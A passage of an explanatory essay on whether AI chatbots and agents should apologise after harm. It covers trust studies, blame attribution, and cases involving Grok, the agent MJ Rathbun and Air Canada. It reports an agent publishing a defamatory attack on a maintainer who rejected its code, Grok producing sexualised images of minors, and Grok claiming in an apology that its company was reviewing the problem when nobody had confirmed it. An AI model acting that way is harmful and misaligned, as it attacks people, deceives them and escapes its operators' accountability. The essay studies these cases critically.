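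About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. A typical comment was that they didn't want to be "left in the dark". Those who chose the rote version mostly liked its brevity. Some people found empathic apologies patronising, grovelling or fake, though each of these complaints accounted for less than 3% of the rejections.

In the career case, the explanatory apology admitted the chatbot's "biased assumption" but attributed it to stereotypes in its training set. Some participants took this as an excuse, which is probably why the apology did worse. The same problem can arise whenever a system describes how it works, since even a true account of the cause may sound like a refusal to accept blame.

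After inventing an article, the chatbot explained that it makes mistakes because it generates responses from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification". This is a warning, and anyone who takes it seriously will check the next reference too. Across all three mistakes, about 7% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said that the explanation made the chatbot less credible. If a chatbot invents references, a user who finds it less credible understands it better, even if they like the apology less.

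The experiment measured which apologies people preferred, and it can't show that any apology repaired trust. Participants judged somebody else's conversation and had lost nothing. The chatbot always corrected its mistake successfully, and the user, Alice, replied, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" The researchers asked whether participants would trust a chatbot to be right next time after each kind of mistake, but not after each kind of apology. People were more willing to trust it after it gave the wrong time than after it gave biased advice or invented an article.

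### Correcting the mistake

The correction, which Ashktorab and colleagues kept constant, may matter more than the words around it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared ways of delivering a correction. Its 120 participants spent about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and told them it liked Italian food. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, a web page, or a second chatbot introduced as Dr Kerry.

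All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally well, but they left Drew with different reputations.

| Who corrected Drew | Drew's trustworthiness (out of 7) | Drew's expertise (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The first row differs from the others by about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. One participant said that Drew's willingness to check and correct its own statements made it "appear more honest". Another applied a rule about people, saying that anyone who corrects their mistakes earns more respect.

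Sen and Lee's conclusion that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility goes slightly beyond their evidence. They measured credibility only after the correction, and every group saw the chatbot make a mistake, so it may have lost some credibility in every group and lost less when it corrected itself. Their experiment also tested correction, not apology, so it doesn't show whether adding "I'm sorry" would have helped.

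People are right, to some extent, to trust a chatbot more because it corrected itself, since a system that finds its own errors is more useful than one that leaves them for somebody else. But Drew hadn't found an error, because the researchers wrote both the mistake and the correction, and Drew had the same information about spinach in every group. A commercial chatbot could gain the same trust by correcting itself after a user complains, which shows much less about its ability to detect errors.

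People who liked Drew more and told it more about themselves during the friendly conversation also changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew delivered the correction. The researchers see this as a reason for chatbots to build rapport. It is also a reason for caution, because in other work they cite, social connection made people more susceptible to a chatbot's false claims.

A system can go further and show that it has improved, which gives users something to check that a promise does not. Sen and Lee describe research on robots in which demonstrating an improvement raised trust above its original level, whereas apologies, denials, explanations and promises never fully restored trust after repeated failures.

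### Robots that keep making mistakes

Research on robot apologies predates research on language models, and its results are less encouraging. In an early scenario study, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2010) found that people felt closer to a robot that apologised and judged it more competent and likeable. People who valued their relationship with a service responded particularly well to an apology, while those who mainly wanted the job done responded better to compensation.

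Later results were mixed. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Harland and colleagues describe an experiment in which an apology restored a robot's likeability but did much less for its perceived intelligence. Apologies between people have a similar limit. The tax accountant who apologised for her ignorance seemed more honest than one who denied it, but no more competent.

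Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, both then at the University of Michigan, tested what happens when the robot keeps failing. They used a virtual warehouse in which a person and a robot handle boxes together. In a version described by the University of Michigan, the robot deliberately picked up a few wrong boxes and then gave one of four responses:

- Apology: "I'm sorry I got the wrong box."
- Denial: "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong."
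- Explanation: "I see that was the wrong serial number."
- Promise: "I'll do better next time and get the right box."

Of the four responses, the explanation helped the robot's perceived integrity the most. It is also the only one that includes a cause the person could check, although it is too short to explain why the robot misread the number.

Innovation Toronto's *Three strikes and you are out!* describes a larger experiment, with 240 participants, in which a robot failed repeatedly and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these ever fully restored its trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst. People seem to have treated the robot's mistakes with the boxes as better evidence than anything it said about them.

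Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing results. They included only studies that compared a repair attempt with no repair, a comparison missing from much of the work on chatbots. Apologies and explanations were the most effective strategies. Although the overall effect was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to have produced it, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Esterwood as saying it was "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

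This should lower expectations for a one-line apology from a robot, but it doesn't show how well apologies from language models will work. A modern model can refer to the specific failure, answer follow-up questions and adjust its tone to the person's anger. Those abilities might make its apologies more persuasive than "I'm sorry I got the wrong box", but they might also lead to the long, emotional messages that some of Alice's readers disliked.

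### Ratings and behaviour

Nearly all of the results so far come from questionnaires. What people do after an apology matters more to their safety, but fewer experiments measure it.

In a simulated office evacuation, Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner (2015) varied when a robot apologised for guiding people badly. An apology straight after the mistake did not restore people's willingness to follow the robot. An apology did help if the robot gave it during the emergency, when asking people to follow it again, possibly because they had the apology in mind as they decided.

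The result is useful to designers but also worrying, because a robot that has just led someone the wrong way may do so again during a fire. If an apology is most persuasive when someone is deciding whether to follow the robot, it can also do the most harm then if the robot is still unreliable. A coding agent poses a similar risk when it apologises for one deletion and immediately asks for permission to run another command.

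People's behaviour can also depend on the kind of failure they think has occurred. In a robot experiment with 82 participants, people were more likely to retaliate when the robot's failure looked like a breach of integrity and the robot denied it. Between people, denial has usually worked better than apology after such failures. Designers therefore can't assume that what works between people will work for a robot, even if people respond to it socially.

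Satisfaction and spending can also diverge. Ashktorab and colleagues describe earlier work in which compensation may have pleased people more at first, but an apology that acknowledged and explained the failure did more for their trust and willingness to return. Yet at Uber, a coupon raised spending and an apology alone did not. Uber's apologies came from a company, not a machine, but the result is a reason to doubt that many customers who say they would return actually do.

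Some people react to a failing robot by avoiding it. The University of Michigan's School of Information (UMSI) reports Robert's concern that workers may bypass a robot they no longer trust, and that their own performance may suffer. Esterwood adds that people may then never see that the robot has learned from its mistake. Both consequences are plausible, and they are the best practical reason for wanting a robot to regain some trust.

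### When restored trust is deserved

Restored trust helps the user only if the system deserves it. Someone who trusts a system less than its reliability warrants will waste time or give up a useful tool. The opposite error, overtrust, is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. An apology tends to increase trust whether the user trusts the system too little or too much.

Suppose the studio's agent carries out 1,000 clean-up operations a year and 2% of them go wrong, which makes 20 failures. An employee checks 80% of the operations, chosen at random, and a check always catches a failure in time to undo it. She catches 16 failures and misses

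1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.80) = 4.

The agent then apologises for one of the failures so convincingly that she relaxes and checks only 50% of its operations. She now misses

1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.50) = 10.

The apology does not lower the agent's failure rate, but the studio now has two and a half times as many undetected failures. To keep that number at 4 with only half of the operations checked, the failure rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.8%.

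Checking less is sometimes the right choice. If each check takes a minute, the employee saves 300 minutes a year and misses six more failures, so checking less is worthwhile if each undetected failure loses her less than 50 minutes. If the agent is filing invoices, and a misfiled one takes ten minutes to find, she was checking too much. If it is deleting wedding albums, she should have checked every deletion. The apology doesn't change how often the agent fails or how much harm a failure does, and the right amount of trust depends on both.

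Apologies are most worthwhile when the user would otherwise stop using a good tool. Suppose each operation takes five minutes by hand. With the agent, the employee spends one minute checking each operation and half an hour undoing each of the 20 failures, so 1,000 operations take her 1,600 minutes instead of 5,000. If one failure makes her so angry that she goes back to working by hand, she loses about 57 hours a year. An apology would be well worth having if it calmed her down and she kept using the agent and checking its work. Calming her is also good in itself, especially if she would otherwise have taken her anger out on a colleague.

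An explanation can do better still by telling her where to look. Imagine that the agent's apology says, correctly, that it goes wrong mainly with folders that share a name. Only 100 of the 1,000 operations involve such folders, but they account for 15 of the 20 failures. The employee checks all 100 of them and 400 of the other 900. She catches the 15 failures, and of the remaining five she misses

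5 × 500/900 ≈ 3.

She now misses fewer failures with 500 checks than she did with 800. She trusts the agent more with most folders and less with some, as its record justifies. But if the explanation is only a plausible guess, she will concentrate her checks in the wrong place.

The fall in checking from 80% to 50% is hypothetical, and none of the experiments described here measured how an apology affects checking. If apologies from language models have as little effect as those in Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis, they will cause little overtrust, but they won't keep many people using a useful tool either. Companies can't consistently claim both that a chatbot's apologies win customers back and that the apologies don't affect how cautious those customers are.

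The balance between the two cases depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that gets a restaurant's opening hours wrong can do limited damage, and a customer who calms down loses little by trusting it again. Overtrust is the greater danger with an agent that still has permission to delete files after it apologises, because one of the six extra failures could be impossible to undo. The employee's anger might be useful if it makes her reduce the agent's access.

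### From missing dishes to deleted databases

How people react to an apology for a botched takeaway order may not show how they would react to one for the loss of a company's database. Researchers can't ethically destroy people's work to test an apology, so they use vignettes, short written scenarios that participants imagine themselves in. Vignettes let researchers change one sentence of an apology and keep everything else the same. But participants who imagine losing a meal feel little of what a hungry customer feels, and people tend to overestimate how well they will react to an apology.

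"Severe" is also relative. In *Is a Chatbot More Effective*, the severe failures were a missing item the customer had paid for and a rude reply. Participants rated their severity at 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the mild failures. No participant in these experiments faced a loss like Crane's at PocketOS or had customers of their own to answer to.

Larger losses could make apologies less effective, if victims who need their data back find words insulting. Larger losses could also make a good explanation more valuable, because there is more to recover and more to prevent. The takeaway experiment gives some support to the first possibility, since people were less forgiving of a chatbot's response when the missing item was one they had paid for. It is a reasonable guess that they would be even less forgiving about a deleted database.

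Experiments also differ from real incidents because experimenters write the mistake, the explanation and the correction, so the explanation is true within the story and the correction usually works. An agent's account of a real incident may be wrong, but participants who prefer an explanatory apology in a vignette have not had to decide whether to believe it.

Most experiments also end within minutes, so they rarely show whether trust lasts until the next failure, or whether users start to resent a well-written apology after reading it repeatedly. The participants in the takeaway experiments were about 24 years old on average, and nearly two-thirds were women. They may not respond as a system administrator working in the middle of the night would.

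In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test whether a joke helps a robot's apology after minor errors and backfires after serious ones. They will use an online warehouse simulator and ask participants how much they trust the robot and whether they intend to use it again.

The available results are most useful for everyday service, where people prefer some explanation to a bare "sorry", respond better to humans than to AI when they feel insulted, and think better of a chatbot that corrects itself. To test whether apologies make people careless with agents, researchers could study records that some agent software already produces. For example, coding tools often ask users to approve a command before running it. A company could vary whether its agent apologises after an error, then compare how often users open the details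 of the next command, how long they spend on them, and how many harmful commands they approve.

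## Whether an AI apology hides the people responsible

Suppose the photography studio's agent writes to the couple, "I deleted your photographs through my own carelessness." If they accept this, they may never ask why the studio let software delete the only copies. The apology would have led them to misattribute responsibility, blaming an agent that cannot bear it instead of the studio, which can. Critics sometimes call this accountability laundering when the people at fault benefit from the confusion.

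### The argument against making machines apologise

Kureha turns this worry into an argument about robots, which applies equally well to AI agents:

1. An apology claims responsibility for a wrong.
2. Today's machines cannot bear responsibility.
3. People assign them some responsibility anyway, and an apology encourages this.
4. So a machine's apology draws blame away from the developers, operators and organisations that deserve it.

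The first step follows from the definition of an apology as an admission of responsibility. Kureha bases the second on broad agreement among philosophers that current robots are not responsible agents. He adds that holding something responsible is pointless if it cannot suffer. Altehenger and Menges would dispute this last claim because they think blaming a machine can have a point, but they also doubt that a machine can deserve blame.

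The android Erica illustrates the third step. Its developers wanted people to keep talking to it when its speech recognition failed, so they planned to split the blame between the robot and the user. Erica first said "I'm sorry", which placed the blame on the robot. If the problem continued, it asked the user to speak more clearly, which shifted some of the blame to the user. This plan can work only if people are willing to treat a robot as something that can be at fault.

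The fourth step matters mainly because the people behind a machine may not fix it if they never accept that they were at fault. Kureha also mentions a concern that a child in a children's hospital might trust a robot that has apologised for hurting them, even though nobody has improved it. He thinks frequent apologies from machines could eventually make human apologies less meaningful.

A reviewer of Kureha's paper suggested that the robot could send its developers an error report whenever it apologised. Kureha replied that the listener still couldn't tell whether anyone had acted on the report, whereas a person who apologises usually commits to putting things right. The listener can't check a company's promise when it is made either, but can at least complain to the company later if it breaks the promise.

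For simplicity, the argument assumes that no human apologises alongside the machine. If the studio's owner also phones the couple, they will know whom to hold responsible, but the agent's message may still make the owner's fault look smaller. Kureha wonders why anyone would then involve the machine at all. One reason is that the agent can tell the couple straight away and the owner can phone in the morning.

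Another objection is that the people behind the machine may not be responsible either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that increasingly autonomous machines create a responsibility gap, because nobody controls them closely enough to deserve blame for what they do. A related difficulty is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a technology that it is hard to say whose fault a failure was. Kureha answers that robots like Erica are too simple to create a gap, and that an organisation can accept responsibility when no individual is clearly responsible, as Microsoft did for Tay. The first answer is less convincing for an AI agent that can work for days without supervision.

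### Accepting an apology as make-believe

People might accept a machine's apology without really believing the machine is to blame. Filmgoers flinch at a monster they know isn't there, and Kureha cites experiments in which people hesitated to switch off a robot that begged them not to. Yet most people, when asked directly, say robots have no feelings. On this view, the couple could play along with the agent's apology and still send their complaint to the studio.

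Kureha doubts that people treat responsibility this way. In research on how people perceive minds, people resist the idea that a robot can feel but are more willing to grant it self-control and moral judgement. They may therefore treat a robot's sadness as fiction while sincerely thinking that the robot is partly at fault.

A later experiment on driving supports him. According to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, participants insisted that AI driving assistants were just tools but held them partly responsible for how well the human drivers did, which they did not do for an instrument without AI. The result was the same whether or not the assistant used language, which is a problem for the third step of Kureha's argument. If people share responsibility with a machine that doesn't use language, an apology may not be the cause.

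Kureha argues that even if people were only pretending, the pretence could affect how they behave. Robots act in the real world and respond to the people they deal with, so the line between fiction and reality is less clear than in a cinema. This is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence that make-believe apologies change whom people hold to account.

### Small failures and serious ones

Kureha's argument allows for some apologies from machines. When the robot Erica mishears someone, the person only has to repeat a sentence, and nobody responsible for the robot has done anything seriously wrong. An apology from Erica may put the responsibility in the wrong place, but this matters little. Tay's hate speech was a serious failure that Microsoft could have done more to prevent, so an apology from Tay would have obscured Microsoft's responsibility.

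He also points out that people accept misplaced apologies from one another. The Japanese ski jumper Sara Takanashi apologised after officials disqualified her at the Beijing Olympics over her suit, and the public debated whether she needed to. Some businesses hire out people to apologise for what their clients did. Banning machines from making any such apology would hold them to a stricter standard than people.

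Letting machines apologise also has some merit. Handling complaints exhausts workers, who have to control their own emotions while strangers shout at them, and some writers want robots to take over this work. A chatbot can apologise to a customer who is furious about a cold pizza without getting upset.

Kureha would judge each case by how badly the people behind the machine behaved and how strongly the listener believes the machine is to blame. Young children need particular care because they may not distinguish fiction from reality. He also suggests building a robot that never apologises, to make people question their habit of apologising for trivial things.

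If we judge cases one at a time, we can miss a serious wrong made up of many small ones. Suppose a shop's chatbot overcharges 50,000 customers by £2 each. Each customer who notices gets a brief apology and forgets it, and each apology looks as harmless as Erica's. But the shop has kept £100,000 it was not owed, and someone there ought to answer for it.

### Grok's two notes

Grok is a chatbot that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs on his social network X. In late December 2025, it began fulfilling large numbers of requests to alter photographs of other people, often by undressing them, and posting the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

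On 28 December, Grok produced a sexualised image of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. A user later told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The note, reproduced in Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), expressed deep regret, described "a failure in safeguards" and added, "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues." When a user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels" and signed off "Unapologetically, Grok".

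If a person had sent both notes, readers would have wanted to know which one was sincere. But the user's request determined the attitude of Grok's notes, so neither was evidence of what anyone at xAI thought. Yet many news outlets reported the apology without mentioning the request. Newsweek's headline said that Grok "Apologizes", and Reuters reported what "Grok says", though it later changed its headline. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* attributed the chatbot's words to the company.

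xAI had admitted nothing. It answered press enquiries with an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies", which is also what it sent to Gizmodo for *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children*. Meanwhile, Musk was posting Grok's pictures of a rocket and a toaster in bikinis.

Arguably the most misleading part of the apology was the claim that xAI was reviewing the problem. A reader might reasonably have concluded that the company knew about the problem and was dealing with it. Grok told another user that "we" had found the lapses and were "urgently fixing them", but nobody at xAI confirmed this. Days later, as Techdirt notes, WIRED saw Grok publish at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes.

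*Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, by the journalist Parker Molloy, argues that headlines about Grok apologizing let xAI's executives escape blame, because readers thought someone was taking responsibility. Molloy would have led with the company's refusal to answer. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, agrees, but also quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for reporters. They had asked xAI for comment and received an insult, so Grok's reply was the only response they had.

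The apology may have hidden xAI's role from some readers, but not from governments or many ordinary users. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reports that a British minister demanded urgent action from X, India gave it 72 hours to remove unlawful content, and Paris prosecutors widened an existing investigation. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* describes users who blamed Musk and xAI's developers.

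X and Musk did more to shift the blame in their own statements. X's safety account said that X removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible, and it repeated Musk's warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Those people did deserve blame, but X did not explain in the statement why Grok had granted their requests. DiResta and Szóka report in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (2026) that Musk later also blamed "adversarial hacking."

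On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image creation to paying users. About a week later, it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored such requests, according to The New York Times, although DiResta and Szóka mention users who still got around the limits. The two credit foreign regulators and public anger for the change, and the apology seems to have played no part in it.

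### MJ Rathbun and its operator

Grok's apology came from a product with a famous owner. When the agent MJ Rathbun attacked a programmer's reputation in February 2026, nobody knew whose agent it was.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh told the agent that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct.

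The agent then published an apology but left the attack online. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. So the attack could keep persuading new readers, whether or not they saw the apology.

The operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, and the operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to blog often and had sent it only brief messages. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". The operator has not explained why he or she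 left the agent running for six days after it published the attack.

The operator's own apology was worse than the agent's. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The "if" leaves open whether any harm occurred, although Shambaugh had described the harm at length. The operator also apologized anonymously, so Shambaugh couldn't hold them to it.

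Shambaugh has published his odds on how the attack came about. The last column adds what a person would have to answer for in each case.

| How the attack came about | Shambaugh's odds | The person's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published it without instruction or approval | 75% | Setting up the agent and leaving it unsupervised |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The attack itself |
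| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, while posing as an agent | 5% | The attack itself |

His evidence for the first explanation includes the agent's 59 hours of activity, which continued day and night and included both the attack and the apology. The attack, which mixed research with factual errors, also appeared too quickly for a person to have produced it by hand. He counts the apology as evidence too, because someone who merely wanted to cause trouble probably wouldn't have apologised, and an attentive operator would probably have taken the post down. But the operator could have invented the whole account, and had reasons to play down their part.

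On these odds, there is a 25% chance that the agent accepted blame in its apology for something a person had ordered, approved or written. A reader of the apology could not have told whether this had happened.

In the 75% case, the fact that nobody chose to attack Shambaugh doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap. Someone who parks on a hill without the handbrake is at fault for the damage, even though they didn't choose what the car hit. The operator ran an agent that could publish anything under its own accounts, and its personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down." It isn't clear whether the operator or the agent wrote that line, but either way the operator could have read the file, required approval for posts, or switched the agent off once the complaints began.

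A real gap in responsibility is more likely when the operator has been careful. Suppose the studio tests its agent for months, limits its access and keeps backups, but a rare fault still destroys one album. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with the doctor in Bovens' example whose patient has an unforeseeable reaction. The studio should still tell the couple and compensate them. Here too, it would be misleading for the agent to say it had been careless, because it would be assigning blame when nobody was at fault.

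MJ Rathbun also explicitly argued for excusing its operator. In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, it said that a boss who corrects an employee only after a mistake "bears less responsibility" than one who preaches restraint beforehand. This seems backwards, since the boss who gave no guidance did less to prevent the mistake. The agent also asked what an operator could do beyond adding a note to the prompt. An operator can remove the agent's access or shut it down. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, partly because the agent also said it had deployed itself.

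Shambaugh contrasts his case with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, which covered his story using quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted the error, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility under his own name. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew whom to blame. Shambaugh wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator, which would help victims whether or not the agent apologised.

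### Does the apology itself move the blame?

Several experiments show that people blame AI systems, sometimes more than the people using them. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78.4 and the user a score of 45. The story included only the AI and the user, so the result doesn't show how much people would have blamed the developer.

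People who blame an AI more do not necessarily blame its makers less. Joo tested this with stories of AI wrongdoing inspired by real life, some of which gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more. They tended to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

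The difference may come partly from arithmetic. Suppose a participant divides 100 points of blame, giving 20 to the AI, 50 to the company and 30 to everyone else. If the AI then seems more human and she raises its share to 40, the others must lose 20 points between them, even if she thinks no better of the company. With separate ratings, she can raise the AI's score without changing the others.

Asking people to rate the company and the AI separately is probably the better way to learn whether they think the company did wrong. But asking them to divide blame between the two may better reflect how they divide their attention. A headline may name only one culprit, and a customer with ten minutes to complain may send only one complaint. An apology could therefore help a company by drawing attention to the AI, without changing anyone's considered opinion of the company.

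Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blaming one agent reduced the blame for the other, whether human or machine. However, in the interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some people attributed an AI's bad behaviour directly to its programmer, including some who knew little about AI. Others criticised the person in the story for continuing to argue with the AI instead of walking away.

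People can also blame the wrong human. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they could barely control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At the studio, this human might be the employee who typed "clear some disk space" and had no say in what the agent could delete. An apology that mentions only the agent and her instruction could make things worse for her while leaving out the owner who set the permissions.

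People also separate who is to blame from who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier work in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Someone might be angry with the agent and still expect the company to pay. If so, an apology from the agent would protect the company's reputation more than its money.

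None of these experiments tested whether an apology changes how much people blame the company. Kureha's claim that it does is an inference from two better-supported findings, that people assign responsibility to machines and that apologies express responsibility. The inference is reasonable, but the effect could be small or limited to apologies that sound especially human.

Kureha's view conflicts with designers' usual aim of restoring trust. Harland and colleagues report that an AI system often recovers better from a failure when it blames itself, particularly when the failure is severe. But severe failures are also when Kureha most wants the responsible humans to come forward. A company that worded its agent's apologies only to restore trust could end up with the kind he objects to.

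There is even less evidence about whose apology people want. In the hotel experiment described earlier, people forgave bad treatment more readily when a human handled the complaint, but nobody asked them who should apologise. Kureha mentions a Japanese comic in which an inventor sends a "Sorry Robot" to apologise at a press conference after his other robots malfunction, and the public is outraged. The joke suggests that many people would find the idea insulting, but it isn't evidence of how many.

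### When a confession exposes people

An agent's message can also draw attention to the people behind it. Grok's apology mentioned a failure in safeguards, for which only xAI could have been responsible. The journalists who treated the apology as a corporate admission were wrong about who was speaking, but their stories connected the images to the company. Gizmodo reports that the apology was viewed more than five million times, so many people probably also learned about the problem from it.

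After the operator released MJ Rathbun's personality file, the agent published more of its configuration, including a copy of the file that matched the operator's but lacked the last several lines. Its comments also indicated that the operator had given it corrective guidance only after the attack. These details helped Shambaugh judge what had happened, and they came from the same agent that argued for excusing its operator.

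A message can therefore hide or expose the people responsible, depending on what it includes. If the agent says only that the harm happened "through my own carelessness," the couple has no reason to look further. If it says "The studio gave me permission to delete original files, and I found no backup," they know what to ask the owner. But the owner, who controls the agent's instructions, could forbid it to mention either fact. The PocketOS agent's confession left out weaknesses in several companies' systems, apparently without anyone telling it to.

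### Apologising for an organisation

The agent could avoid misplacing responsibility by apologising on behalf of the company and not for itself. People do this routinely. In June 2024, Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, stood up at a US Senate hearing, turned to face relatives of people who had died in crashes of the company's aircraft, and said he wanted to apologise "on behalf of all of our Boeing associates".

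Cohen (2024), in *Rights and Duties of Apology*, argues that Calhoun's statement was Boeing's apology because the company's norms empowered him, as chief executive, to speak for it. A mechanic who said the same thing at a bus stop would have apologised only for himself. Calhoun could accept the blame without having built or inspected the aircraft, because the blame was Boeing's.

Authority isn't enough for remorse, however. Cohen thinks a company acts only through its members, so its remorse depends in a complicated way on what they feel and do in their roles. He says it could be undermined if, for example, Calhoun secretly delighted in the deaths, most shareholders didn't care about safety, or factory workers bet on how many passengers would die. He doesn't judge whether the apology succeeded.

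Could a company give an AI agent the same authority as Calhoun? The easiest case is when the studio's owner investigates the deletion, decides that the studio was at fault and tells the agent to send an apology. The agent is then only delivering a message, which is also why Smith allows a translator to convey an apology. Although the words come from a machine, the couple can ring the owner, who knows what the studio has admitted.

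The decision to apologise is harder to delegate. The owner might adopt a rule that lets the agent admit, in the studio's name, any fault it finds and refund up to £500. If the studio honours every admission, the couple get much of what an organisation's apology should provide, including someone they can hold to it. On Cohen's account, remorse would still be a problem. If the agent sends 1,000 apologies a year and nobody at the studio reads them, no one there regrets the failures or resolves to prevent them.

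The studio could reduce this problem by sending each admission to the owner, who would have to confirm it and say what had changed. The agent would then begin the apology and a person would complete it. Without this step, the owner could benefit from the goodwill the apologies create but learn nothing from them.

Grok's apology met none of these conditions. A member of the public chose the subject and the tone, and in its only direct reply to reporters, xAI dismissed them as liars. A chatbot can write "we" without the company having authorised it to admit fault. But a company that wants to benefit from its chatbot's statements shouldn't be able to disown them whenever they work against it.

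Some victims will want a person to apologise, regardless of who has authority. Cohen thinks apologising face to face can matter because the wrongdoer humbles themselves and acknowledges the victim's power to accept or refuse. The families at the hearing could look at Calhoun while he spoke. An authorised message from an agent could be accurate, prompt and binding without giving victims a person to face.

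### Who answers in law

A Canadian case suggests that a company can't escape responsibility by treating its chatbot as a separate party. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when Air Canada's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused him a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay CA$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The tribunal said that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission", as quoted in *Who is responsible when AI makes a mistake?*, an article from the software vendor delight.ai.

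The article's claim that the reasoning applies to any company running AI is too strong, because the tribunal decides small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also concerned false information that a customer had relied on, not an apology. Still, a company would struggle to argue that it is responsible for its chatbot's statements about fares but that the chatbot alone is responsible for the mistakes it apologises for.

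Companies sometimes win such cases. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed or published the accusation, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The court found that OpenAI wasn't liable on these facts. It did not hold ChatGPT responsible in OpenAI's place, and the host received no compensation.

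A company may also say that its employees, not the machine, made the decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool used by the American insurer UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that the company kept using the tool to deny care despite knowing it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. An apology from nH Predict would be worth little to patients in this dispute, because the parties disagree about whether the tool decided anything.

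Lawsuits over Grok may lead to further rulings. DiResta and Szóka note that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over sexualised images of herself, including some based on pictures of her as a minor. American law broadly protects websites from liability for what their users post, but not for content that a company helps to develop. DiResta and Szóka argue that Grok helps to develop the images it generates. If courts agree, pointing to the users who requested the images won't be a complete defence for X.

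Fear of liability is one reason companies avoid apologising, but an apology doesn't always count against them. British Columbia's Apology Act stops courts from using an apology as evidence of fault, even if it admits fault. In England and Wales, an apology doesn't by itself admit negligence. Many American states protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry for your loss", and often only in medical cases, so courts there may still treat "we made a mistake" as evidence of fault.

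Legislators wrote these rules with people and organisations in mind. If the studio's agent confesses without anyone's approval, the owner might want to call the message an apology on the studio's behalf, so that a court in British Columbia would ignore it, but also tell the couple that the agent doesn't speak for the studio. The owner would find it hard to defend both positions. The couple would do better to ask for the agent's command log and the permissions the owner had given it.

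## What an agent should say after it causes harm

The owner of the photography studio, whom we'll call Hannah Cole, can decide in advance what her agent will write after an accident, such as deleting a couple's wedding photographs. She has four main options.

| Design | What people would read or hear |
|---|---|
| Report only | "The clean-up agent deleted the folder June-wedding at 2.14 pm. The storage service keeps deleted files for 48 hours." |
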